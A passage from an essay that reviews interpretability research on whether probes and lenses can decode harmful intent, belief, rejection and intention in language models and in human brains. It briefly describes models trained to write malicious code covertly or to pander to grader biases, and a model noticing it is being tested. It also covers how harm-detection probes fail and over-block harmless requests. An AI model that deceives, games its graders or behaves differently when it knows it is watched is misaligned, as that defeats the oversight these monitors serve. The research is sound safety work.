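There is also better evidence that the model uses what the lens finds than that it uses what an ordinary probe finds. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary by Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness inspired the work, describes one of the interventions. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped its internal representation of "Spanish" for "French". When they asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when they asked for the currency before the euro, it answered "Franc" instead of "Peseta". But when it continued the passage,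 it still wrote in Spanish. So the model used the swapped representation to answer questions and draw inferences, but it must have used something else to choose its words when continuing the passage.

The lens also misses concepts that don't correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. Dehaene and Naccache report that the representations it identifies account for less than a tenth of the variation in any layer's activations.

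### Whether a list of words carries an attitude

The lens comes closest to showing an attitude in models that researchers deliberately trained to behave badly. It listed "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code, and "reward" and "bias" in one trained to pander to the biases of the systems that grade AI answers. Dehaene and Naccache note that in one case the lens showed signs of deceptive intent just as the model began to respond to a prompt that contained no hint of deception.

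This is impressive, but the researchers already knew what they had trained the models to do, and much of their interpretation of the words depends on that knowledge. We can't tell from "secretly" and "trick" alone whether the model is representing that it is tricking the user, that the user is tricking somebody else, or that a character in a story is. A list containing "pathogen", "city" and "secretly" would fit the thriller writer as well as the planner.

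The same word can appear when a model has different attitudes, so interpreting it requires context. Gurnee and colleagues found "fictional" when the model was playing a character other than Claude, and also when it seemed to recognise that it was being tested. According to Dehaene and Naccache, the word also appeared, along with "fake" and "fraud", when researchers gave the model fabricated search results. The model was pretending in the role-play, but in the other two cases it was apparently judging that something it encountered was not genuine.

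Another experiment suggests that the layer in which a word appears may be more informative. The researchers gave Claude a passage that implied France without naming it, by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower. They then asked it to name either that country or a different one. Removing the representation of "France" from later layers made Claude less likely to say "France" in both cases. Removing it from earlier layers barely affected Claude's ability to name France when asked, but made it say "France" about five times as often when it was supposed to avoid the word. So Claude apparently needs the early representation to avoid the word, while the later one helps to produce it. Someone who saw only "France" on a list could not tell whether the representation was helping Claude say the word or avoid it, though someone who knew what each layer does might. This agrees with the earlier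 argument that an attitude depends on how the system uses a state.

### Three meanings of "harmful intent"

Papers on AI safety often describe probes for "harmful intent". The phrase can mean the harm in a request, the aim of the person who makes it, or the aim of the model that receives it. Each can occur without the others:

| Case | Would fulfilling the request help to cause harm? | Does the asker aim at harm? | Does the model aim at harm? |
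|---|---|---|---|
| A planner asks a well-behaved model for help in spreading a pathogen | Yes | Yes | No |
| A safety tester sends the same request to check that the model refuses | Yes | No | No |
| A planner asks when the local library closes | No | Yes | No |
| A programmer asks for ordinary code from a model trained to write malicious code | No | No | Yes |

The probes discussed in the rest of this section learn to detect harm in a request. Their developers typically take harmful requests from one dataset and harmless ones from another. Many of the harmful requests come from AdvBench, which researchers assembled to test whether language models would comply. Those researchers were not planning to carry out the requests, so the labels would be wrong if they were meant to describe the asker's aim.

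Better training could not make a probe of this kind recover the asker's aim in every case. If the planner and the safety tester send exactly the same words in a new conversation, the model computes the same activations for both, apart from negligible numerical differences, so the probe must give them the same score. The activations can reflect the asker's aim only if something in the text reveals it. They might also encode the model's own aim, but a collection of harmful and harmless requests doesn't provide labels for that.

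### A stable direction for harm

The best case for this kind of probe comes from *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, April 2026), which tested twelve small language models from four families. Llorente-Saguer took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and looked for a single direction in the activations that separated them. On new requests, including harmful ones from two other collections, the best method reached an average AUROC of 0.982.

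The "intent" in the title is the harm in the request, since each request's label depends on its source dataset. A classifier trained on such labels may learn some other difference between the datasets. Every AdvBench request ended with a full stop and hardly any of the Alpaca ones did, so a classifier that looked only at the final punctuation mark could reach an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer noticed this and removed the punctuation, but datasets can differ in many less obvious ways.

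He also tested versions of the models in which other people had removed the mechanism for refusing harmful requests. The probe's AUROC changed by no more than 0.003, which is good evidence that it isn't just detecting an impending refusal. A high score is also weak evidence of what the model will do, because the probe works equally well whether or not the model still refuses.

The direction is stable in some respects, but it can change with how the activations are summarised. Llorente-Saguer compared two methods at the same layer. One takes each activation's highest value anywhere in the request, and the other takes the values at the last token. The two gave directions about 73 degrees apart, and removing the last-token direction from the activations hardly affected detection by the other method. He concludes that a probe finds a direction that depends on the extraction method, "rather than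 a unique computational feature".

A probe with an AUROC of 0.982 can still make many mistakes. When Llorente-Saguer set the threshold so that the probe flagged only 1% of harmless requests, it caught 79.7% of the harmful ones.

### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

AdvBench and Alpaca differ in topic as well as in harmfulness, so a probe could separate them well without detecting what the person wants done. *The Entanglement Wall*, a preprint by Dominik Schwarz (2026), tested this with 450 matched pairs of requests. In each pair, one request is for harmful help and the other is for help with legitimate work. For example, one might be for help adapting a malicious program for unauthorised use, and the other for help analysing it during an authorised security investigation.

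Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled them by hand. He counted a request as harmful if fulfilling it would materially help someone do harm, and alarming vocabulary alone was not enough. He divided the pairs into four groups and used one group of 70 as the main test. He first reviewed that group without being shown which request in each pair was meant to be harmful.

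The probe follows a recipe close to Llorente-Saguer's. For each of five language models, Schwarz:

1. ran 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca requests through the model and recorded the highest value that each activation reached in each request;
2. subtracted the average for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones, which gives a direction from "harmless" to "harmful";
3. scored requests by how far their activations lay along that direction;
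4. used another 100 requests of each kind to choose the best layer and set the threshold, placing it so that about 95% of these harmful requests scored above it.

He then applied the probe unchanged to the matched pairs. For comparison, he tested it on other AdvBench requests and on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as "How can I kill a Python process?"

| Model | AUROC, AdvBench against XSTest | AUROC, 70 matched pairs | Pairs in the right order | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
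|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 |

The probes caught nearly every harmful request, but they also blocked between 68.6% and 98.6% of the harmless ones. At the same thresholds, they had blocked at most 1.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest. A developer who had checked the probes only against XSTest would have thought false alarms were very rare.

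### Ranking well and deciding badly

In most pairs the harmful request did get the higher score, so the probes were detecting something relevant. But a filter has to apply one threshold to every topic. Suppose that three pairs get these scores:

| Topic | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 2 |

In every pair, the harmful request scores higher than the harmless one. But to catch all three harmful requests, the filter has to flag every score of at least 3, which also blocks the harmless requests on topics A and B. If it flags only scores above 8, it blocks no harmless requests but misses two of the three harmful ones. The AUROC, which compares harmful and harmless requests across topics as well as within them, is 6 out of 9, or about 0.67.

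In this example, the score depends more on the topic than on what the person is asking for. Something similar may have happened in the experiment, though Schwarz does not claim to have identified the cause.

Changing the threshold did not solve the problem. Schwarz kept the probes' scores, chose a new threshold using some of the matched pairs, and tested it on the others. The average of the two error rates (harmful requests missed and harmless ones blocked) was still between 22.9% and 32.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. He also trained three other kinds of classifier on the original AdvBench and Alpaca activations. They blocked at most 21.4% of the harmless requests but caught only 20.0% to 67.1% of the harmful ones.

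Schwarz uses the term "Entanglement Wall" for this combination of strong ranking on broad data and poor decisions on matched data, and he set numerical criteria for it in advance. Three of the five models met all of them. The two Qwen models gave mixed results, mainly because the error with the new thresholds was not clearly above his cut-off of 20%. The experiment therefore shows a serious failure of these probes, but it does not show that every possible probe would fail.

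### What training on matched pairs recovers

For three of the models, Schwarz trained new classifiers on the matched pairs themselves and tested them on pairs left out of training. These classifiers did far better than the original probes. The AUROC rose to between 0.980 and 0.995, and the average of the two error rates fell to between 3.6% and 11.4%. Classifiers trained on the 70 pairs also worked well on two of the other groups, with AUROCs from 0.930 to 0.982. The activations therefore contained information that distinguishes the harmful request from the harmless one, but the original probes had not isolated it.

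This is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a better filter, but it is weaker evidence that the model itself recognises what the person is asking for. Classifiers that saw only the text reached AUROCs between 0.908 and 0.955 on the 70 pairs after the same kind of training, so much of the difference between harmful and harmless requests must be visible in the wording. Language models wrote the drafts and one person selected them, so the two kinds of request may also differ in phrasing in ways that real requests would not.

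The activations were more useful when the training data came from AdvBench and Alpaca. Text-only classifiers trained on those collections fell to between 0.535 and 0.567 on the matched pairs, little better than guessing, while the activation probes scored at least 0.701.

Another partly successful method didn't require training on matched pairs. Schwarz trained a probe on a separate collection of 4,082 requests in 43 categories, using a method that accounts for how activations normally vary together. Two versions caught 87.1% to 97.1% of the harmful requests in the 70 pairs and blocked 12.9% to 25.7% of the harmless ones. That is a large improvement on the original probes, but it still blocks a lot of legitimate work. On the other three groups, the two versions blocked fewer harmless requests, but in the worst case they caught only 56.2% of the harmful ones.

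Schwarz says that he labelled the request as written, not anyone's unexpressed intent, and that the experiment doesn't cover facts such as whether a person really has authorisation. No independent person checked his labels. A language model that he used as a second judge agreed with 94.2% of them, but it classified the two requests in a pair as having the same form only 72.1% of the time, so some pairs may be less closely matched than he intended. Looser matching would make the requests easier to tell apart, so it probably doesn't explain why the original probes did so badly.

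### Harmless requests that sound harmful

Tsatsos (October 2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found a milder version of the same problem with probes trained on XSTest, this time including its unsafe prompts. The safe and unsafe prompts contain the same alarming words, so vocabulary is a poor guide to the label. The label records what a well-calibrated model should refuse, which is again a fact about the request. Across four language models, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931 on types of prompt absent from their training data. The best text-only classifier reached 0.728, so the activations clearly improved prediction here.

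Much of that advantage disappeared on prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, where the probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840 and the text-only classifier scored 0.640. At their default threshold, the probes flagged no more than 3% of everyday instructions but 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sound harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect "the appearance of harm rather than harm itself". These false-alarm rates are lower than most of those in Schwarz's experiment, but the probes also missed 19% to 41% of the toxic prompts. The labels come from the benchmark's own moderation, so some of these errors could be labeling mistakes.

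Tsatsos also tested whether a probe still works after further training, by applying each probe unchanged to two later models trained from the original. The test bears on Lewis's idea that one scheme of interpretation could serve a whole kind of system. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC on XSTest hardly changed. Llorente-Saguer found a similar pattern in three of his four model families. In the fourth, Gemma-3, the direction turned by 73 degrees between the original model and its chat version, and the share of harmful requests caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 75.1% to 17.5%.

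Thresholds were less reliable than rankings. A threshold that Tsatsos set to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. When he kept the default threshold and moved the probes to later models trained on a stronger model's outputs, the probes flagged 38% to 68% of the benign prompts that sound harmful.

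## Believing, rejecting and refuting

The fourth mind in the pathogen example argues that a certain attack would fail, and to do so it has to represent the attack about as carefully as a planner would. An inspector could clear it by showing that it rejects the claim that the attack would work. Belief and disbelief are among the easier attitudes to study, because researchers can ask people whether they think a statement is true and can check many statements themselves.

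### Three ways of not believing a claim

Rejecting a proposition means taking it to be false, and refuting it means showing by argument that it is false. Not believing it is weaker than both, because someone who is undecided or has never thought about the matter also doesn't believe it. Let Q be the proposition that the attack would work. A mind with a credence of 0.02 in Q rejects it, and a mind with a credence of 0.5 is undecided. A mind that has never heard of the attack may have no credence in Q at all.

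*Self-referential belief shares common neural correlates with general belief* cites Alexander Bain's 1859 argument that the real opposite of belief is doubt rather than disbelief. Bain has a point, because someone who rejects a proposition is as settled about it as someone who believes it, and both can act on their view. Truth and certainty are therefore separate questions, and in *The Neural Basis of Testable and Non-Testable Beliefs*, Howlett and Paulus (2015) had 14 adults in a scanner rate each proposition on both.

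Refuting Q takes much more thought than rejecting it. A common method is to suppose that the attack goes ahead, work out what would have to happen next, and find a step that is impossible. The refuter then has the whole plan in mind and agrees with the planner about the steps that would work. The refuter's reasoning, like the vaccine designer's, may differ from the planner's only at the end, when the refuter rejects Q.

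Philosophers also disagree about what rejection is. Gottlob Frege held that denying Q is asserting its negation, in this case that the attack would not work. On this view a decoder needs to recognise only one attitude, but it must detect the "not" in the content. Others, such as Ian Rumfitt, treat denial as just as basic as assertion. If they are right, the decoder must distinguish two attitudes to the same content. A decoder that missed the "not" or mistook denial for assertion would wrongly report that the refuter believes Q.

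The imagined ban would permit both believing and rejecting Q. The vaccine designer may well believe that the attack would work. But rejecting Q would be good evidence for the defence, because nobody can sensibly plan to do something by a method they are sure will fail.

### Whether understanding a claim means accepting it

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert defended a view he found in Spinoza, that understanding a claim already involves accepting it and that rejecting it is a second step that takes effort. He contrasted this with a view he associated with Descartes, which seems more natural, that people first understand a claim and then decide whether to accept it. If Gilbert is right, the refuter briefly believes that the attack would work, and a decoder that detected a belief at that moment would be correct.

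Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, taught people the supposed meanings of Hopi words with sentences such as "A monishna is a star". After each sentence, the screen showed whether it was true or false. On some trials, participants then had to press a button when they heard a tone, which interrupted their thinking. In a later memory test, the interruption made them more likely to remember false sentences as true, but not to remember true sentences as false. The Spinozan view predicts this result if the interruption prevents the second step. In a 1993 study, Gilbert and other colleagues gave people crime reports that contained statements marked as false. Readers who had to do another task at the same time let the false statements influence the prison sentences they recommended.

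But the asymmetry has other explanations. Learning that a monishna is not a star tells people almost nothing, so they have little reason to remember it. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) used statements that would be informative if false, the effect of interruption disappeared. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009) found that readers who knew something about the subject could reject false claims even while distracted. Vorms and colleagues (2022) repeated the Hopi experiment with some implausible sentences, and people who were interrupted tended to remember those as false.

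Eric Mandelbaum defended the Spinozan view in *Thinking Is Believing* (2014). A defender can reply to the later experiments that people still accept a claim first, and that background knowledge then overturns the belief very quickly. But a memory test is less likely to detect a belief that is overturned sooner, so a defender who says this loses much of the support that Gilbert's method seemed to provide. The later results make it unlikely that people accept everything they understand for long enough to matter. Still, an inspector would be wise not to rely on a single reading from the first moments of a thought.

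### Belief and disbelief in the brain

Harris, Sheth and Cohen (2007), in *Functional Neuroimaging of Belief, Disbelief, and Uncertainty*, looked for differences in brain activity between these three attitudes. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity, to scan 14 adults as they judged written statements true, false or undecidable. They included statements about mathematics, geography, religion, ethics, the participants' own lives and other subjects to look for differences that did not depend on the topic.

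Scientific American's *Adam's Maxim and Spinoza's Conjecture* gives some of the mathematical statements, including "(2 + 6) + 8 = 16" and the statement that 62 can be evenly divided by 9. Another, 1.2⁵⁷ = 32608.5153, is correct, but hardly anyone could tell by looking at it. The labels came from the participants' own answers, so someone who pressed "undecidable" for this equation counted as uncertain.

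According to UCLA Health's *Different areas of the brain respond to belief, uncertainty*, belief and disbelief differed mainly in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain linked to emotion and reward. Disbelief especially engaged areas including the anterior insula, which is involved in disgust. Uncertainty produced a stronger signal in the anterior cingulate cortex, which often responds to conflict and error, and a weaker one in the caudate, which plays a role in movement. Ethical and mathematical beliefs showed similar patterns.

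A second experiment was better designed to separate attitude from content. Harris, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *The Neural Correlates of Religious and Nonreligious Belief*, scanned 15 committed Christians and 15 nonbelievers, who usually gave opposite answers to the same religious statements. The attitude therefore differed while the wording stayed the same. In both groups, and for both religious and ordinary statements, the signal in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex was again stronger during belief than during disbelief, in that it fell less far below its resting level.

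The same experiment shows how a decoder could go wrong. Several regions responded more strongly to statements that contradict Christian doctrine, such as "The Biblical god is a myth", both when Christians rejected them and when nonbelievers affirmed them. If the researchers had scanned only Christians, they might have mistaken this response for a sign of disbelief. The comparison meant to reveal areas more active during disbelief found two, neither in the insula. The suggestion from the first experiment that false statements might disgust people therefore has weak support.

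Harris and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation relies on reverse inference from active brain regions to mental states. Their results are also averages over many trials, whereas an inspector would need to read one judgement at a time.

In *Single trial decoding of belief decision making from EEG and fMRI data*, Douglas, Lau and colleagues (2013) tried to decode belief and disbelief from single trials. They trained a separate classifier for each person and tested it on that person's remaining trials. The classifiers correctly identified belief or disbelief in about 80% to 91% of fMRI trials, depending on the algorithm. With electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp, the range was 86% to 93%.

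These figures are impressive, but they may overstate how well the classifiers distinguished belief from disbelief. In the EEG data, the most informative moment for belief came more than half a second earlier than the one for disbelief. In the 2009 experiment, people also took longer to answer "false" than "true" (3.95 seconds versus 3.70). A classifier could therefore do well partly by detecting how far someone had got with the task. In the fMRI analysis, the researchers kept only trials that belonged to a run of identical answers, then divided them at random between training and testing. Blood oxygen changes slowly, so a test trial's recording could overlap with that of a neighbouring training trial with the same label, which may have raised the scores.

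### Decoding an instruction to feel more or less

People usually can't believe or disbelieve something on instruction. But they can try to change their emotional reaction to it, so researchers can assign different stances toward the same content. In *Emotion regulation or dual task?*, Sambuco, Versace and colleagues (2026) showed pleasant and unpleasant pictures to 107 people while recording EEG. They asked participants either just to look at the picture or to reinterpret it to enhance or suppress the feeling it gave them.

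The participants reported that this worked. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated unpleasant pictures at an average intensity of 5.38 when enhancing, 5.10 when just looking and 4.79 when suppressing. But in the EEG, both instructions reduced the late positive potential by about the same amount overall. This slow wave is larger when people see emotional pictures than when they see neutral ones. If it reflected deliberate control of emotion, enhancing should have increased it and suppressing should have reduced it. Sambuco and colleagues conclude that the wave shrinks because reinterpreting a picture is an extra task that takes attention away from the picture.

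They also trained classifiers on the signals from the whole scalp:

| Distinction | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional or neutral picture | 75.2% | 70.6% to 79.9% | 0.86 |
| Enhance or suppress | 55.1% | 49.1% to 61.2% | 0.51 |

The second interval includes 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. But the researchers' claim that no signal related to the instruction exists anywhere on the scalp in the first second is too strong. The interval also includes 61%, people may need longer than a second to reinterpret a picture, and scalp electrodes could miss activity deep in the brain. Still, the comparison shows that it can be much easier to decode what someone is looking at than what they are trying to do about it, even when their own reports suggest that they are succeeding.

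### Truth probes and negation

In language models, researchers have mostly approached belief through truth. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) recorded a model's activations for statements labelled true or false and trained a classifier to tell them apart. Burns and colleagues (2022) found a way to do without labels. They turned each question into two statements, one answering yes (*x*⁺) and one answering no (*x*⁻), and trained a probe to give each a probability *p* so as to minimise

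loss = [*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + [the smaller of *p*(*x*⁺) and *p*(*x*⁻)]²

The first term penalises the probe when its probabilities for a statement and its negation don't add up to 1. The second penalises probabilities near 0.5. A probe that gives 0.95 and 0.05 has a loss of 0.0025, while one that gives 0.5 for everything has a loss of 0.25.

Properties other than truth can also do well on this measure. A probe that gives 1 to every "yes" statement and 0 to every "no" statement has a loss of exactly 0. Burns and colleagues guarded against this by removing the average difference between the two groups before training. But Farquhar and colleagues (2023) showed that other features can still do just as well as truth. If a prompt includes a character's opinion, for example, the probe may learn to predict that opinion.

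Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested both approaches on simple negations. Probes that worked on ordinary statements did not reliably work on the same statements with a "not" in them. Someone who believes that Paris is in France should reject the claim that Paris is not in France, so a probe that fails on negations is a poor candidate for a belief detector.

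Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth Is Universal*, offered an explanation. They found that two directions in the activations mattered. Movement along the first, *t*, depends on whether the whole statement is true. Movement along the second, *u*, also reverses when the statement contains a negation. Apart from an average for the topic, this gives

activations ≈ (±1) × *t* + (±1) × (±1) × *u*

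where the first sign in each term is + for true and − for false, and the last sign is + for statements without a negation and − for those with one. Without negations, *t* and *u* always move together, so a probe trained only on such statements has no reason to separate them and learns roughly *t* + *u*.

To see the result, suppose that *t* and *u* are perpendicular and that *u* is twice as long, so that *t* = (1, 0) and *u* = (0, 2). The probe then learns the direction (1, 2):

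| Statement | Truth | Activations | Score along (1, 2) | Score along *t* alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | False | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | True | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | False | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The probe classifies the first two statements correctly and the last two incorrectly. Applied to the refuter's thought that the attack would not work, such a probe would indicate that the refuter considers this false and therefore thinks the attack would work. Including negated statements in the training data fixes this by allowing the probe to find *t*.

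### From truth to belief

Even a probe that handles negation may detect something other than belief. It might respond to how often people repeat a statement, which correlates with truth. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions that an internal state should meet, at least to some degree, before we call it a belief:

1. Accuracy: it should usually be right about matters on which we'd expect the model to be well informed.
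2. Coherence: it should respect logical relations, such as that between a statement and its negation, and should not change with mere rewording.
3. Uniformity: the model should represent truth in the same way across subjects.
4. Use: the model should rely on it to decide what to do or say.

These conditions are sensible and fit the functionalist view of belief. Most probing experiments test accuracy, and some test coherence and uniformity. Testing use requires an intervention. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, moved a model's activations along a truth direction and caused it to treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Such experiments are the best reason to think that models use the information along these directions as well as carrying it.

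Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found that some models don't have a consistent truth direction, although more capable models tend to do better, particularly on negation. Probes trained on simple statements could also work on logical combinations of statements and on question answering. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added a third category for statements that are neither true nor false as far as a model could know, such as claims about invented places. They found a separate signal for these statements, and the signals for true and false were not always exact opposites. This matters for telling whether a model rejects a claim or merely doesn't believe it, because a probe with a single scale from false to true would tend to put an unknown statement somewhere in the middle or force it to one side.

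All of these experiments use statements already known to be true or false. The refuter's claim about the attack may be unsettled, so the inspector would be relying on a probe in a case where its makers could not have checked its accuracy.

### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

Refusing a request is different from rejecting a claim. A model may refuse to help with an attack because it represents the attack as likely to work.

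Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that a model represents that a request is harmful and that it will refuse along different directions in its activations. Harmfulness was clearest at the end of the user's request, and refusal just before the reply. Changing activations along the harmfulness direction could make a model judge harmless requests to be harmful, while changing them along the refusal direction could make it refuse without reversing its judgement of harmfulness.

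This helps explain Llorente-Saguer's finding that a probe for harmful requests still worked in models that no longer refused. It is also one of the clearer cases in which researchers have separated something like a judgement from something like a decision. But a judgement about the user's request and a decision about how to reply don't show whether the model believes any claim in the request.

### Thinking of a word on request

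Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can change what it represents when told to, while its output stays the same. The test worked like this:

1. Lindsey obtained a vector for a word such as "aquariums" by asking the model to talk about it, recording the activations just before the reply and subtracting the average for other words.
2. He asked the model to write out an unrelated sentence and to think about aquariums while writing it. In another version, he told it not to think about them.
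3. At each token of the copied sentence, he compared the activations *a* with the word's vector *v*, using the cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (*a* · *v*) / (length of *a* × length of *v*)

This is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Vectors for unrelated words provided a baseline.

All the Claude models tested represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. In most of them, the representation stayed above the baseline even when they were told not to think about the word. The gap usually appeared in the second half of the network. In Claude Opus 4.1, the representation then faded to the baseline by the final layer, so it had little chance to affect the words the model wrote. In the older Claude 3 models, it was still present in the final layer.

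Other researchers repeated the measurement and found the effect beyond Claude, in 14 open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, with between 0.3 billion and 235 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). Every model represented the word above the baseline when told to think about it. When the models were told not to, their representation of the word stayed near the baseline or slightly above it. The gap showed no clear trend with model size.

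*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a variant that uses the Jacobian lens instead of cosine similarity. The researchers had Claude models copy a sentence and either told them to concentrate on a target while copying, forbade them to think about it, told them it was irrelevant to the task, or mentioned it without any instruction. On tasks where the target was a category such as citrus fruits or a sum such as 3² − 2, a bare mention brought it to the top of the lens's list almost as often as an instruction to concentrate on it, and forbidding the thought did so about as often as a bare mention. The target reached the top much less often when the models were told it was irrelevant, although some trace of it usually remained.

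The researchers compare this to the "white bear" effect, in which people told not to think of something think of it more than they otherwise would. A ban on thinking about pathogens would have the same problem, since a mind that tried to suppress every such thought might fill its activations with representations of pathogens.

### An attitude or only attention

The gap between "think" and "don't think" may be evidence of an attitude, since the word is the same in both prompts and the model seems to take a different stance to it. Some of Lindsey's controls support this. Telling the model that it would be rewarded if it thought about the word had much the same effect as a direct instruction. When the reward depended instead on whether the user thought about the word, the gap between reward and punishment was much weaker or absent. The gap was also weak or absent for statements such as "I don't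 often think about aquariums". So the model was responding to whose thinking the prompt was about, and not only to a "not" or a pleasant word near "aquariums".

A simpler explanation is attention, the mechanism by which a language model copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. Lindsey suggests that the model may mark some tokens as worth attending to. An instruction to think about aquariums would then strengthen the connection between the copied sentence and the earlier word, and an instruction not to would weaken it. He suspects that this mechanism developed for when users ask a model to talk about a topic. The effect also appears in models with fewer than a billion parameters, which suggests that it doesn't need a sophisticated mechanism.

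The results for different wordings favour this explanation. If the model were adopting an attitude of avoidance, we might expect a strict prohibition to work at least as well as a remark that the topic is irrelevant. When measured with the lens, the prohibition worked worse, which makes sense if prohibiting a thought draws attention to it and calling it irrelevant draws attention away. This evidence is not decisive, because the researchers who tested the 14 open models, using cosine similarity, found no advantage for the "irrelevant" wording.

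Thinking of aquariums is different from accepting or rejecting a claim about them. A better test would have a model copy the same unrelated sentence while accepting a claim about aquariums in one case and rejecting it in the other. The word "aquariums" would be equally worth attending to in both cases, so a difference in the activations would be better evidence of belief and disbelief.

Two further results come closer to showing rejection. The workspace researchers told a model not to think about each of 40 concepts while it copied a sentence. Words beginning with "fail" appeared among the lens's top five on 93% of trials, and "damn" on 82%. In the same model before its training as an assistant, the figures were 17% and 30%. Neither appeared in either version when the model was told to think about the concept. The researchers tentatively interpret this as the model registering its own failure.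 But the instruction alone might produce these words, and the researchers had almost no successful attempts for comparison because the forbidden concept appeared in nearly every trial.

In the other experiment, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes on which people reasonably disagree, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its answer, committing it to the option it had not preferred. Immediately afterwards, the lens showed a strong "BUT". This was much weaker when the prepared answer matched the model's preference or contained a factual error. Yet the model went on to argue for the option it had not preferred in 88% of cases. After factual errors and similar mistakes about other people's preferences, it defended the answer only 3% of the time.

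The "BUT" looks like an objection that the model left out of its output. On a functional view, though, this is hard to call rejection, because the model mostly behaved as though it had accepted the option. The word could also be the start of a candidate reply that the model didn't give. To use it as evidence of rejection, an inspector would have to show that removing it changes how the model reasons about the option.

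## Intending: plans, predictions and options under consideration

A mind can believe that an attack would work without intending to carry it out, so an inspector also has to look for an intention. Philosophers have described fairly precisely what an intention does, which gives us a standard for judging whether an experiment has decoded one.

### What an intention settles

In *Intention*, Anscombe contrasts "I am going to be sick", which is usually a prediction, with "I am going to take a walk", which usually expresses an intention. Someone who expects to be sick has evidence for it, such as nausea, whereas someone who intends to take a walk doesn't need evidence but can normally answer the question "Why?" with a reason for walking. Anscombe uses this question to pick out intentional actions.

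In Anscombe's best-known example, a man is pumping poisoned water into the supply of a house. He moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to fill the tank, and fills the tank to poison the people in the house. Asking "Why?" about each action reveals the next part of his plan. She held that if he made the same movements and knew the same facts, but was only doing his usual job for his usual pay, he would not be poisoning anyone intentionally.

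In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman described intentions as parts of larger, usually incomplete plans. Suppose that on Monday someone decides to fly to Rome on Friday. The decision settles the matter, so they can stop comparing Rome with staying at home. It persists unless they have some reason to reconsider, such as a strike. It also shapes their further planning, since they now have to work out how to get to the airport and can turn down a dinner invitation for Friday without weighing the dinner against the trip.

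A desire to be in Rome does none of this by itself. A person can rationally want both to be in Rome on Friday and to be at the dinner, but they can't rationally intend both while knowing that they can't do both. A detailed plan is weak evidence of an intention, because someone who is still weighing the trip, and so has no reason yet to refuse the dinner, may look up flights and compare hotels as thoroughly as someone who has decided to go.

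Predicting one's own action is also different from intending it. A man may predict that he will lose his temper at a meeting without intending to, and he may take steps to prevent it. An intention also doesn't require a confident prediction. In Donald Davidson's example, a man pressing hard on his pen intends to make ten carbon copies, although he doubts that the last one will be legible.

Bratman also gives a test that separates intending a result from only foreseeing it. One bomber intends to kill civilians to terrorise the enemy. Another intends to destroy a munitions factory and knows that the same civilians will die. Both then consider a troop movement that would lead the enemy to evacuate the civilians. The first bomber has to rule it out because it would defeat his plan, while the second has no such reason. An inspector could give a restarted copy of a program a similar choice to test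 whether it intends a result or only foresees it. Criminal law draws a related line between purpose and knowledge, and neuroscientists have looked for this difference in brain scans.

One of Bratman's examples suggests a ban on intentions alone would be too narrow. A man plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. He knows the games are linked so that he can't hit both. Trying for both is a sensible way to hit one, but intending to hit both would be irrational. Bratman concludes the man is trying to hit each target without intending to hit it. A mind that pursued two attacks, knowing that only one could succeed, would intend neither by Bratman's strict definition, so the ban would have to cover trying as well.

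### Intentions with an "if"

Most intentions have conditions, even if people don't mention them. Someone who intends to go for a walk usually doesn't intend to go in a thunderstorm. If a ban exempted conditional intentions, the planner could escape it by intending to release the pathogen only if nobody was watching.

But some minds that think "if attacked, retaliate" intend nothing of the kind. Four states are easy to confuse:

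| State | Before any attack | If an attack comes |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional intention: "If attacked, I will retaliate" | Prepares whatever retaliation would need | Retaliates without having to decide again |
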